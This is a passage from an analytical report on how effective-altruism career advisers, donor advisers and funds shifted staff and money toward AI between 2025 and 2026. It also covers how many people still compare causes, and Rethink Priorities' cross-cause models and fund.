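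Neither Probably Good nor Animal Advocacy Careers is known to have expanded enough by late 2026 to replace what 80,000 Hours stopped doing, and it is unclear whether anyone started the separate biosecurity and nuclear service it had suggested. Some student groups had begun giving career advice themselves. One required career conversations in its introductory course, using a worksheet adapted from 80,000 Hours. Its organizers said the conversations were most useful to people curious about effective altruism or choosing a graduate school. Student volunteers can help a newcomer think through a decision, but they rely on others for research into which careers do the most good.

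## Donor advisers and funds: who moved toward AI and who did not

Donors who can't decide between global health and AI need the same broad advice as an undecided student. They are most likely to get it from a donor adviser, an organization that studies charities, recommends some to clients, and often runs funds that pool clients' money.

### How an adviser's pivot differs from a research group's

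When a research group changes focus, its managers assign staff new subjects, and the change shows in its publications. A donor adviser's managers can also reassign staff, but most of an adviser's influence comes from money that belongs to its clients. Its researchers may decide that AI matters most while the clients keep giving to climate projects. Its grants may also shift toward AI because it gains a rich client who already cares about AI.

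The share of money that a donor adviser directs to AI can rise without anyone changing their mind about which cause is best. If five clients give $2 million each and one of them gives to AI, AI gets 20 percent of the $10 million total. If a sixth client then gives $40 million, all of it to AI, the share rises to 84 percent, and the adviser needs more AI staff to investigate the new grants.

Clients can also change their preferences. Many new donors have no settled view, and the adviser chooses which experts they meet and which grants they see. An adviser can therefore create some of the demand it serves. Outsiders can rarely tell when this happens because much of the advice is private. They have to rely on staff lists, fund totals and the opening or closing of programs.

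### Longview Philanthropy

Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018 to advise major donors. Longview's *Grantmaking* states that it concentrates on future generations because every individual counts equally, including people not yet born. Longview makes grants on AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity.

Longview compares causes mainly at the start of its process, when its staff look for problems that are large, neglected and open to quick progress. They then choose promising subfields and investigate individual grants, asking what each would change, what would happen without it, and why it might fail. If at least two staff members consider a grant exceptional, they send clients a written recommendation that includes predictions and the best case against the grant.

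In early 2025, according to *Doing Prioritization Better*, Longview Philanthropy had three full-time staff choosing among AI projects and two choosing among nuclear projects. Comparing causes took about 0.05 FTE, or two hours a week. Later counts come from its *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) and the staff list on its website in November 2026.

| Date | AI | Nuclear weapons | Comparing causes | AI share |
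|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Start of 2026 | 6 | 4 | | 60% |
| November 2026 | 10 | 4 | None listed | 71% |

Both teams doubled during 2025, so AI's share stayed the same. In 2026 only the AI team grew. The first row gives full-time equivalents and the others count people, including a chief of staff in the last row, so a difference of one person means little. Nobody on the 2026 list works mainly on biosecurity, although Longview Philanthropy still names it as a grantmaking area. In June 2026, Longview advertised for up to three more people to work on US AI policy, under the title *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, at base salaries from $120,000 to more than $240,000.

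Longview directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects between January and mid-November 2025, but it did not break the total down by cause. The AI Safety Funder Bulletin estimated Longview's AI giving alone at $60 million that year. The two figures are consistent only if Longview directed a good deal more money in December or the Bulletin's estimate was too high.

The clearest sign of growth is a private fund that Longview started in late 2024 for work on the most advanced AI systems. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund raised $20 million by September 2025 and gave $11.1 million to 18 organizations for research, engineering, advocacy and similar work. Longview offers the list of grants to people considering a gift of more than $100,000, so the public cannot judge how the money was spent.

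Longview also runs a private fund for digital sentience, one of the subjects that Good Ventures, the largest donor, gave up in 2024 and reopened in 2025. The fund kept money available for the subject after Good Ventures left. One reader objected on the EA Forum that the fund would probably pay for miscellaneous research and unfocused efforts to build a field. Zach Freitas-Groff, who manages the fund, replied that about half of recent money had gone to building the field and about 40 percent to research, and that the subject still had few of the researchers, engineers and lawyers it needed.

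While these private funds grew, Longview closed its public one, the Emerging Challenges Fund. It had opened the fund in August 2022 so that anyone could support work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. More than 2,000 people contributed, and the fund granted over $3.5 million in four years. The Frontier AI Fund granted three times as much in its first nine months. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* attributes the closure to the "sustained time and attention" that a public fund covering several causes requires, and to Longview's greater strength in advising major donors.

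That reason is unrelated to the merits of AI, but the closure still affects how Longview compares causes. *Doing Prioritization Better* found that Longview's main example of cause prioritization was dividing this fund's money among AI, biosecurity and nuclear projects. Longview had never spent much time on this, and the task ends with the fund. Longview worked on AI before 2022 and still has a nuclear program, so its change is better described as rapid growth in an existing cause than as a pivot.

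### EA Funds and its AI fund

EA Funds lets donors choose a cause and leave the choice of grants to specialists. In 2025 it had separate funds for global health, animal welfare, the long-term future, and effective altruism infrastructure. Most of its staff had full-time jobs elsewhere, and together they amounted to about seven full-time equivalents (FTE). Its leaders spent about 0.1 FTE comparing causes.

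In mid-2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund resigned and closed it. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, many of them to individuals and new groups. It could fund anything that might improve the long-term future, but it had concentrated on AI risk for several years.

The fund's departing lead explained the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Few others had made grants for AI safety in 2017, but many now did. The managers had other work that seemed more valuable, such as Oliver Habryka's new funding platform, Lightcone Commons. The lead also thought full-time grantmakers seldom develop deep knowledge of a field, because they spend too little time building organizations or doing technical work. Some of the most promising grants, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, created legal and reputational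 risks for the fund's parent, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The lead had begun to avoid considering grants the parent would find difficult.

EA Funds replaced the old fund with the Transformative AI Fund, under a new full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who had run an AI grantmaking program at another foundation. The new fund started with about $1 million, of which roughly $0.9 million came from the old one. The old managers kept about $2.8 million to spend on existing applicants and long-term projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons.

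The new fund will mostly make grants below $150,000 for technical AI safety, AI governance, and supporting work such as forecasting. A small minority of grants may go to subjects such as digital sentience. The fund will support biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they overlap with AI, because its staff see fewer opportunities and have little expertise in those fields. It planned to publish its first report on grants before the end of 2026.

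Most of the old fund's money already went to AI, so the change was smaller than it appears from the two names. But a researcher with a biosecurity project unrelated to AI, who could have applied to the old fund, cannot apply to the new one.

EA Funds' largest recent growth was in animal welfare. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which absorbed EA Funds on July 1, 2025, reported that the Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million that year, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. In *EA Organization Updates thread* (Tremlett, 2026), the fund's managers said they hoped to raise and distribute more than $20 million in 2026. EA Funds credits this success to the fund's full-time chair, and it then chose to appoint one for AI. The other funds were only maintaining basic operations in early 2026 because they had no full-time chair.

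### Giving What We Can

The two closures left Giving What We Can without a recommendation. Its researchers usually assess the organizations that pick charities, rather than picking charities themselves, and divide donors' money among the organizations they trust. Since 2023, its Risks and Resilience Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks, had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund.

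Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the organization's favorable view of the Long-Term Future Fund did not automatically apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which had a different team and scope. Its researchers approached eight possible evaluators in 2026 and found only one ready for assessment, Longview's nuclear weapons fund. They expected to finish that assessment by December and to assess others, including the Transformative AI Fund, in early 2027.

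Giving What We Can sent the donations it received before October 2026 to the two closing funds for their last grants. If it approves the nuclear fund, some later donations will go there. It will hold the rest until it completes the 2027 assessments, because it wants to serve donors with different worldviews and considers nuclear policy only one way to reduce catastrophic risk. Its catastrophic-risk fund may therefore have an approved recipient for nuclear policy but none for AI for some months.

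Longview had referred its small donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, but noted that it had not evaluated the fund in depth and that some of the fund's money had gone to the Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can did not turn to AI, but decisions at two other organizations limited what it could offer.

### Founders Pledge

Founders Pledge, which has more than 70 staff, advises entrepreneurs who promise part of their personal wealth to charity. Its spending on AI is small but rising. According to its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025), its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave $1.67 million to ten grantees in 2025 for nuclear, biological and AI risks combined. In the first half of 2026, the fund directed over $1 million to AI alone.

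Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* explains the grants by saying that the risks "are no longer hypothetical". It cites Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can break into computer networks without human help. By their own account, the fund's managers were responding to progress in AI, and they did not mention requests from members.

Climate work still receives far more money than AI. Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025) lists $40 million for 2025 and at least another $40 million planned for 2026. At that rate, the climate fund would spend about $20 million in six months, compared with a little over $1 million for AI. In 2025, Founders Pledge also started the Catalytic Impact Fund, which is outside AI. Devex's *Philanthropic initiative launches long-term fund to replace USAID stopgap* describes it as a successor to the emergency giving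 that followed US foreign aid cuts.

Fund totals exclude the money that donors give directly on an adviser's recommendation. In January 2024, outside philanthropists gave the Carnegie Endowment about $2.5 million on the advice of Founders Pledge fund managers, more than the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund granted in all of 2025. Founders Pledge members may be giving more to AI than the fund does, but the known figures do not support calling this a pivot to AI.

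### Organizations that kept their subject

GiveWell had 77 employees in January 2025, and *Doing Prioritization Better* counted about 39 of them as researchers, all working on global health. Coefficient Giving, its largest institutional donor, raised the amount set aside for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 from $175 million to $1 billion. It justified this one-time increase by saying that it expected more money from Good Ventures and other donors in later years. Founders Pledge lists a *Chronicle of Philanthropy* article whose headline describes the increase as "banking on an AI windfall". Money made in AI may therefore pay for malaria prevention as well as AI safety.

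Animal Charity Evaluators had about 16 employees in 2025, 12 of whom did research, and moved about $10 million a year to animal charities. Ambitious Impact, which researches ideas for new charities and trains people to start them, had the equivalent of about four full-time staff choosing projects within causes and 0.1 to 0.2 comparing causes. In early 2026 it appointed new executives to lead its expansion and invited applications for two more rounds of training.

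The Happier Lives Institute ranks charities by how much they improve people's own sense of wellbeing. In December 2025 it opened a fund that gives 90 percent of its money to recommended charities and keeps 10 percent for the institute's research and operations. Its director reported in Tremlett's thread that the fund had raised $116,000 by February 2026 and that the institute had found no better charities in 2025 than in 2024. It still recommends work on mental health, malnutrition and lead poisoning.

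None of these four is known to have given a public reason for staying out of AI. The simplest explanation is that each has built its staff, methods and reputation around one kind of problem and would have to start again to work on AI. GiveWell's malaria researchers might believe AI matters more and still be much better at judging malaria programs than AI projects, so their decision to stay is poor evidence of what they think about AI.

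The Centre for Effective Altruism directly faced the choice of whether to move toward AI. Its board was open to other strategies while it looked for a new chief executive after the FTX collapse. In August 2024, the new chief executive announced that the organization would promote the principles of effective altruism over any one cause. The organization says it did so because those principles "remain the best answer" to the question of how to do the most good with one's time and money.

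It then grew from 42 core staff to 66 in 2025, although 13 of the newcomers transferred from EA Funds or from the operations team of its parent charity. It reported that 20 to 25 percent more people took part in its programs than in 2024. Few of its staff compare causes. Housing the Transformative AI Fund does not contradict the strategy, since it also houses funds for animals and global health.

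### Where the demand for AI advice came from

Longview's clients were already partly persuaded of the case for AI safety. In early 2025 it opened a service for people who wanted to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety and who, in its words, "already understand the case". It had recently held events for finance professionals and for employees of a technology company. It also raised money quickly for the Frontier AI Fund, which suggests that it found willing donors.

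But Longview described its core work as educating people who give, or could give, more than $1 million a year and advising them on AI, biosecurity and nuclear policy. In this work, it helped to form donors' preferences. Longview says it never simply tells donors what it thinks they want to hear, and it has long held a view of future generations that makes catastrophic risks seem very important. People who doubt that view will probably choose another adviser, so Longview's donors are not a random sample of rich people.

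Open Philanthropy paid for part of this work. It gave Longview $15,961,273 for general support in October 2024, after an earlier general grant of about $4 million, both under its program to build capacity for reducing global catastrophic risks. The largest donor to AI safety was thus supporting an organization that recruited other donors to the same field. The grants meant that Longview could employ AI specialists before its own clients had given enough to justify them, though they do not prove that Open Philanthropy chose Longview's causes, which also include nuclear weapons.

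The new fortunes made in AI came too late to explain most of this growth. Longview doubled its AI team in 2025, before Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated that the promise by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80 percent of their wealth was worth about $37.8 billion at that month's valuation. When the company went public that autumn, the promise was worth $112 billion. But many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

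Advisers and funds were already preparing for this money. EA Funds opened its AI fund partly because Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, had estimated that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. EA Funds argued that too few organizations could use such sums well, so somebody had to pay for new ones first.

Nobody yet knows which causes the new donors will choose. Some have close ties to effective altruism. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. Global health and animal charities are also preparing to approach the new donors, according to KSL.

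Judging by the evidence from 2025, advisers probably moved toward AI because they already thought it was important, had money from Open Philanthropy to hire specialists, and found donors ready to listen. Expected AI wealth became an important reason only in 2026.

### The moves compared

The shares below use different measures, so they show change within an organization better than differences between organizations. The Rethink Priorities figures are rough estimates that include the projects it sponsors. A blank cell means no figure exists.

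| Organization | Route | Date | AI share before | AI share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Reassigned staff to AI | March 2025 | 32% of podcast episodes | 80% (target) |
| Rethink Priorities | AI policy team leaves as IAPS | Summer 2026 (planned) | 55% of spending | 25% of spending |
| Legal Priorities Project | New name (LawAI) and agenda | 2023 to 2025 | | All research |
| Forethought | New team and agenda under an old name | 2024 | | |
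| Convergence Analysis | New agenda, same name | March 2024 | | All programs |
| QURI | Stopped new work; founder joined Google DeepMind | 2026 | | |
| Longview Philanthropy | Hired AI staff; closed its public fund | 2025 to 2026 | 60% of grantmaking staff | 71% of grantmaking staff |
| EA Funds | Replaced its long-term fund with an AI fund | 2026 | | |
| Founders Pledge | More AI grants from an existing fund | 2026 | | |
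| Giving What We Can | No move; lost both recommended funds | 2026 | | |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | No move; kept to principles over causes | August 2024 | | |
| GiveWell | No move | | 0% of researchers | |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | No move | | 0% of researchers | |
| Ambitious Impact | No move | | | |
| Happier Lives Institute | No move | | | |

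## How many people still compared causes in 2025

Outsiders can't easily tell how many of the people who moved to AI had been comparing causes, because few organizations publish how their staff divide their time. In *Doing Prioritization Better*, Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team, which compares causes itself, made estimates for ten organizations, based mostly on figures from March 2025.

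### The count

For most organizations, the team started from the staff list on the website, left out people in operations, and classified everyone else by their department's work. It checked some figures with the organizations, usually in a brief exchange, and called all the figures rough. The ten organizations included the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies the security threats that general-purpose AI may pose. The last three columns are in full-time equivalents (FTE).

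| Organization | Basis of the estimate | Within causes | Cause prioritization | Cross-cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | Researchers on its website | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 16 employees, less about 4 in operations | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rethink Priorities | Time of each research team, plus 15 FTE for IAPS | 30.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Global Priorities Institute | 16 full-time researchers and part of the time of 19 affiliates and scholars | 4.2 | 15.8 | 0.6 |
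| Open Philanthropy | Grantmakers and researchers, by team | 59 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Ambitious Impact | 3 permanent researchers, with fellows and contractors | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 80,000 Hours | Web team, leaders and other staff | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GovAI | 22 staff, 20 affiliates at 15 percent of full time, and short-term fellows | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Staff for AI and nuclear grants | 5 | 0.05 | 0 |
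| EA Funds | Mostly part-time fund managers | 7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Published total | | 198.1 | 19.5 | 3.95 |
| Share | | 89% | 9% | 2% |

The ten organizations devoted 23.45 FTE to comparing causes and more than eight times as much to working within them. The totals given for the two right-hand columns are wrong and should be 19.55 and 3.9, but the errors cancel, so the combined figure is correct.

The team classified 45 grantmakers and 14 researchers at Open Philanthropy as working within causes. Twelve of the researchers belonged to groups with "cause prioritization" in their names, seven in global health and five in global catastrophic risks, but the team reasoned that each group stayed inside its own area. The 1.5 FTE in the next column represents occasional internal comparisons, some of them by Open Philanthropy's leaders.

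The former lead of the catastrophic-risk group later supported this classification on the EA Forum, writing that despite its name, the group had not really done cause prioritization as most people would understand it. It had helped grantmakers with various projects and tried to improve how they evaluated grants. Those grantmakers already had wide remits and more expertise than the group, and Open Philanthropy wound the group down in 2025. The lead thought a separate group worked better in global health, where researchers can study new literatures and build quantitative models. Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team, which was unrelated to the one at Rethink Priorities, also ended in the second half of 2025 as its members left for other jobs.

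### The two losses of 2025

80,000 Hours has zeros in the last two columns because the team reclassified it after the March 2025 announcement. The team estimates that until then, 80,000 Hours staff spent three FTE on cause prioritization, one on cross-cause comparisons and one within causes. The four FTE spent comparing causes were about 11 percent of the 37 staff that 80,000 Hours reported for 2024, close to the 10 percent target that a staff member gave in 2020. The figure had been about one FTE higher until a researcher left the web team in 2024.

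With those four added back, the ten organizations had 27.45 FTE comparing causes just before 80,000 Hours turned to AI, and 23.45 afterward. The Global Priorities Institute, which supplied 16.4 of the remainder, closed that July. Without it, the total is 7.05, about a quarter of the original figure.

These figures are calculated from the published table and assume that nobody replaced the lost work. Four-fifths of the loss came from the closure of an academic institute, and one-fifth from an organization's pivot to AI. Rethink Priorities supplied 5.2 of the 7.05 FTE that remained, and Open Philanthropy supplied 1.5. Longview's 0.05 probably ended with its public fund.

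The size of the loss depends heavily on how one classifies the Global Priorities Institute. The team wrote that the institute generally did not compare causes or name specific projects. Its researchers studied questions that anyone making such comparisons has to answer. Its philosophers wrote about how much people not yet born should count and whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should decide what to do. Its economists asked how well the results of a trial in one place predict results elsewhere.

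Whether the institute's work counts as comparing causes depends on what a donor needs. To choose between bednets and a law on AI testing, a donor must decide how to weigh future people and tiny probabilities, and the institute did more work on such questions than any other organization on the list. But a donor who has already settled them needs estimates of what the bednets and the law would achieve, which the institute rarely supplied. If its work is excluded, capacity fell 36 percent, from 11.05 FTE to 7.05, entirely because 80,000 Hours turned to AI.

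The figures may also overstate how much research ended when the institute closed. They include 20.6 FTE for the institute. If each of its 16 full-time researchers counts as one, affiliates and scholars supplied the other 4.6. Many affiliates presumably had jobs at other universities and could continue their research there. If the affiliates and scholars spent four-fifths of that time comparing causes, as the institute did overall, and kept doing so, about 3.7 FTE would have remained.

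| Assumption | Before 80,000 Hours turned to AI | After it turned to AI | After the institute closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published classification | 27.45 | 23.45 | 7.05 |
| The institute's affiliates continue elsewhere | 27.45 | 23.45 | 10.7 |
| The institute's work does not count | 11.05 | 7.05 | 7.05 |

The number of people remaining is therefore more certain than the number lost. Under any of these assumptions, the ten organizations had between 7 and 11 FTE comparing causes by August 2025.

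### Why the Global Priorities Institute closed

The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in 2018 to work on unresolved questions that matter to people trying to do the most good. It brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists, ran 20 workshops, and trained young economists who went on to 14 places at universities such as Berkeley, Chicago and the London School of Economics. It closed at the end of July 2025 without giving a reason on its website. It expected "a community of interested researchers" to continue much of its work.

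Lack of money is one possible explanation. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £2,065,000 for the group's operating costs, probably in February 2023, and its later grants for the same purpose totaled £2,395,000. All of these grants were part of Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, so the movement's largest group for foundational cause prioritization depended partly on the budget for a single cause.

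Before the closure, a departing director told a reader on the EA Forum that money had become harder to get and that this had changed some decisions. The director also said that Open Philanthropy was not the only funder and that the reader had exaggerated the institute's dependence on it. The institute had begun running its fellowship for doctoral students less often, but mainly because it took so much of the researchers' time. A shortage of money is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the closure.

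Changes of leadership may also have made the institute harder to sustain. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was its founding director. Eva Vivalt later took leave from the University of Toronto to run it, as she explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. The director who wrote about the funding was resigning for personal reasons, and Adam Bales, a philosopher at the institute who wrote about the risks of AI, was to take over as acting director.

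Another Oxford institute with ties to effective altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute, had closed in April 2024 after a dispute with the university. According to Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, the Faculty of Philosophy told it to stop hiring and raising money, and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. The faculty has not made its reasons public. This closure is only weak evidence that Oxford also forced the Global Priorities Institute to close.

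The institute reported where its trainees went next, but not where its other staff went. One senior researcher, MacAskill, clearly turned to AI. In *Nonprofits*, he says his role as cofounder and senior research fellow ended in 2025. He had started Forethought the year before, so the institute's closure did not cause his move. If many of his colleagues also went into AI work, part of the institute's 16.4 FTE should count toward the movement's turn to AI, even though the institute itself never made that shift.

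The institute's closure attracted little attention. In *barkbellowroar's quick takes*, a forum user was surprised that nobody had raised it, given how much the institute had done to make effective altruism a legitimate academic subject. A reader who asked whether donating to Forethought would support similar research was told that Forethought now worked on AGI, and that none of the groups the institute recommended worked directly on the philosophy of choosing among causes. The departing director had been more optimistic, writing that most global priorities research by then took place at other universities, which showed that the field had matured.

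### Reliability of the estimates

The Worldview Investigations Team chose its ten organizations as examples and did not claim the list was complete. It left out Founders Pledge, Giving What We Can and the Happier Lives Institute. Ambitious Impact, EA Funds and Longview each spent 0.2 FTE or less comparing causes, and ten more organizations like them would add only about one FTE. But if five missing organizations each spent as much time comparing causes as Open Philanthropy, they would double the 7.05 FTE that remained.

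The percentages are less reliable than the numbers of people because they depend on what counts as prioritization. The team counted almost all research and grantmaking, but a GovAI researcher who studies how a rule would work is not necessarily ranking anything. Leaving out GovAI and IAPS (47 FTE in total) raises the share of time spent comparing causes from about 11 percent to 13 percent, even though the amount of that work stays the same. Leaving out IAPS alone raises the share at Rethink Priorities from 14 percent to 25 percent.

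The team also had an interest in the result. It did three of the 3.9 FTE of cross-cause work in the table, and it concluded that the movement might be "radically misallocating its prioritization efforts". Donors who accepted that conclusion would have a reason to fund the team. This is a good reason for caution about the recommendation, but the count shows less sign of bias. The team credited the Global Priorities Institute with 15.8 FTE of cause comparison while admitting that the institute's researchers rarely ranked causes, which someone who wanted such work to look scarce would not have done. Rethink Priorities also published the reasoning behind each number, which makes errors easier to find.

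Counts of staff time don't show how much influence each person had. Open Philanthropy was giving away about $750 million a year, and its leaders decided how to divide the money among causes. If they did so with 1.5 FTE of analysis, each FTE informed the use of $500 million a year. A short internal memo on the balance between animal welfare and AI could move more money than several years of published philosophy. But outsiders can't check an unpublished memo, and students and smaller donors can't use it, even if it is excellent.

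The team counted organizations, not individuals. It thought most cause prioritization in the movement might be informal, done by people deciding for themselves where to work or give. These people rely on published research for questions they cannot study alone, so the loss of professional researchers matters to them.

A second count by someone else would be the best check on this one. Rethink Priorities cited a figure of 2 percent for cross-cause work when raising money for its Cross-Cause Fund, but that figure matches this count and probably comes from it, so it is not independent confirmation. The team that made the count asked readers whether to update or expand it. One reader had found it very valuable but saw little use in another unless something major changed, such as five new organizations of similar importance appearing. The closure of the institute with the most cause prioritization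 in the table was a change on that scale.

### What counts as a cause

The commenter on *Doing Prioritization Better* who had raised the example of farmed and wild animals made the most detailed criticism. The team had used roughly the three main cause areas, and the commenter argued that a finer division might change the count. If doing good were the only cause, all prioritization would be within it. The commenter suggested that with ten or so causes, some of the work counted as within-cause would be cause prioritization.

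The reply was that finer divisions would change little, because a researcher who compares plant-based meat with campaigns against factory farms is still not comparing either with nuclear security. As causes become narrower, research on them also relies less on general features and starts to look like research on projects. According to the reply, however, the distinction would disappear if each "cause" were a single program, such as malaria nets in Uganda.

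The commenter then pointed out that comparing people alive now with people in the far future is a standard example of cause prioritization, even though both fall under human welfare. Almost any two causes share some broader category, so excluding comparisons within a category would exclude nearly all of them. The commenter also asked how to classify a study that compares AI problems with each other, since MacAskill had proposed treating several of them as separate causes.

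The answer to this was that there is "a real tension", but that one researcher's work is different from the whole movement's. A study of farmed and wild animals can contribute to a wider ranking. But if the whole movement only compared vertebrates with invertebrates, it would have given up looking for the best cause.

The commenter hoped that narrow rankings could be combined. If farmed animals rank above people alive today, and wild animals rank above farmed animals, then wild animals rank above people alive today. This works only when the rankings have a cause in common and use comparable measures, and the reply gave reasons why they often do not. Many studies identify the questions that would settle a comparison but don't estimate cost-effectiveness. Those that do estimate it use different units, such as lives saved or reductions in risk, and researchers need moral weights to convert between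 them. Specialists in global health also tend to demand stronger evidence than specialists in catastrophic risks, so their top choices have met different standards.

The commenter eventually judged the results "probably rather robust", but still wanted the exercise repeated with about 15 causes. The published figures allow a rough version. The staff most likely to be reclassified are the 12 researchers in Open Philanthropy's two prioritization groups and the four FTE at 80,000 Hours, whose staff went on to compare AI problems with each other. Reclassifying all 16 would raise the capacity that remained after the institute closed from 7 to about 23 FTE. Excluding the catastrophic-risk group, which Open Philanthropy wound down, would lower that to 18.

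Using a finer list of causes can therefore more than double the estimate of remaining capacity. The higher estimate makes no difference to someone choosing between a malaria charity and an AI safety group, because none of the 16 FTE went to comparing global health, animals and AI.

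## Who has compared causes since 2025, and with what money

After the Global Priorities Institute closed, most of the people still paid to compare causes worked at Rethink Priorities, and its Worldview Investigations Team accounted for more than half of their time.

The team grew out of research on animals. According to *Worldview Investigations Team*, an overview of its early work, Rethink Priorities first tried to find out which invertebrates are sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pain. Its researchers chose observable signs of sentience and searched the scientific literature for evidence of each one. But two sentient animals may differ in how much they can suffer, so Jason Schukraft then studied how much moral weight each species should get. At the end of 2022 Rethink Priorities planned a permanent team for such questions and introduced the members the next year, according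 to its *News*. By November 2024 the team had published a research agenda on how to spend limited altruistic resources.

### The cross-cause cost-effectiveness model

In November 2023, Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities introduced the team's first large tool for comparing causes, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model. It estimates the value of projects in different causes from assumptions the user supplies. According to Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, the model covers research projects as well as direct work.

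The user enters ranges for uncertain quantities, such as how many people or animals a project would reach, how likely it is to work, and how much an animal's suffering counts compared with a person's. The model repeatedly draws values from these ranges and converts each result into a common unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one lost year of healthy life. It then shows how many DALYs $1,000 would avert in each cause and how uncertain each estimate is.

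The result can depend on one input, such as a shrimp's capacity for welfare relative to a human's. A book from the Moral Weight Project puts it at 8 percent. A reader who commented on the report by Davis and colleagues thought one in a million, roughly the ratio of the two species' neurons, was also a reasonable guess. If $1,000 spent on shrimp farms prevented 1,000 years of the worst suffering a shrimp can experience, and the same sum spent on bednets averted 20 DALYs, the shrimp spending would do more good under the first figure and the bednets would do more under the second.

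- If a shrimp counts for 8 percent of a human, the shrimp project averts the equivalent of 80 DALYs, four times as many as bednets.
- If a shrimp counts for one millionth of a human, it averts the equivalent of 0.001, and bednets are 20,000 times better.

A user who thinks the two figures are equally likely gets an average of 40, so the shrimp project still appears twice as good as bednets. It stays ahead as long as the user gives the 8 percent figure more than a one in four chance. But a cautious donor could reasonably choose bednets, because the shrimp money has an even chance of doing almost nothing. The team therefore treats a donor's attitude to risk as another assumption.

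The same difficulty arises with catastrophic risks. In *Causes and uncertainty*, Rethink Priorities noted that anyone who doubts a particular picture of the future should also doubt an estimate that depends on it. Its researchers estimated how fast uncertainty grows with time, and argued that someone who updates beliefs on evidence may reasonably give less weight to longer-range forecasts. A user can do this by counting future benefits over a shorter period, which lowers the value of AI safety work compared with bednets.

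Davis later pointed out another weakness of such models. The first dollars given to a good program usually do more than later ones, so a program's average cost-effectiveness can be a poor guide to what the next donation will achieve. This matters more as AI funding grows, because an estimate from 2023 may describe opportunities that other donors have since funded.

### The moral parliament tool

The first tool requires users to choose one set of values or average over several. The moral parliament tool is for people who are divided between ethical views. Each view gets seats in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the user's confidence in that view, and the parliament decides how to spend a budget.

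Suppose a donor has $100,000 and is 45 percent confident in a view that mainly counts people alive today, 30 percent in one that gives great weight to animals, and 25 percent in one that gives great weight to future people. The donor is considering three projects: bednets, a campaign against crowded poultry farms (which might also reduce the risk of new flu strains), and AI safety research. The table shows the expected good per dollar under each view, on a scale from 0 to 10. All the numbers are invented.

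| Ethical view | Seats | Bednets | Poultry campaign | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 45% | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Animals | 30% | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Future people | 25% | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Average, weighted by seats | | 5.05 | 6.75 | 2.95 |

The simplest way to use a parliament is to spend each view's share of the money on the project that ranks highest under that view. Bednets then get $45,000, the poultry campaign $30,000 and AI safety $25,000. If the donor instead follows the single most likely view, all the money goes to bednets. If the donor picks the project with the highest weighted average, all of it goes to the poultry campaign, which is a good second choice under two of the three views.

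The donor's ethical beliefs and factual estimates are the same in all three cases, and only the rule for combining them differs. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right. Dividing the budget is the safest choice for someone who wants every view to have some influence, but it can leave a good compromise underfunded.

Davis and colleagues reported that in 2025 the team released a new version of the tool that users can adapt to almost any set of views and projects. Davis and colleagues listed comparisons between uses of healthcare resources, global health charities, animal species, and movement-building strategies. Some of these comparisons are within a single cause. A hospital planner could use the same tool as a donor choosing between malaria and AI, so the number of users would not show how many are comparing causes.

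### From tools to a fund

In November 2025 the Worldview Investigations Team proposed to expand its cross-cause work. It would first identify the disagreements that most affect how the movement spends its money, such as those over when transformative AI will arrive or how much animals matter. It would then study the most important ones, and finally recommend how to divide resources.

On May 20, 2026, six months after publishing the plan, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among other funds in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Its recipients include the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which works against lead poisoning, and EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund, according to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*.

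The Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund divides its money using a new model, the Cross-Cause Model. According to *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, the researchers modeled uncertainty about moral weights, how much less later benefits should count, attitudes to risk, AI, and how to combine ethical views. The fund thus combines the questions behind the two earlier tools. Donors who disagree with the team's assumptions can enter their own in an online tool called Donor Compass.

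Before modeling a fund, the staff asked whether they trusted its managers to make good grants, whether they could get data on its cost-effectiveness, and whether early users were likely to be interested in it. They also excluded political giving because, as Rethink Priorities explains on the fund's website, US law bars it from supporting candidates or parties. Donors therefore can't use the models to find out whether a gift to a candidate who favors AI regulation would do more good than one for bednets.

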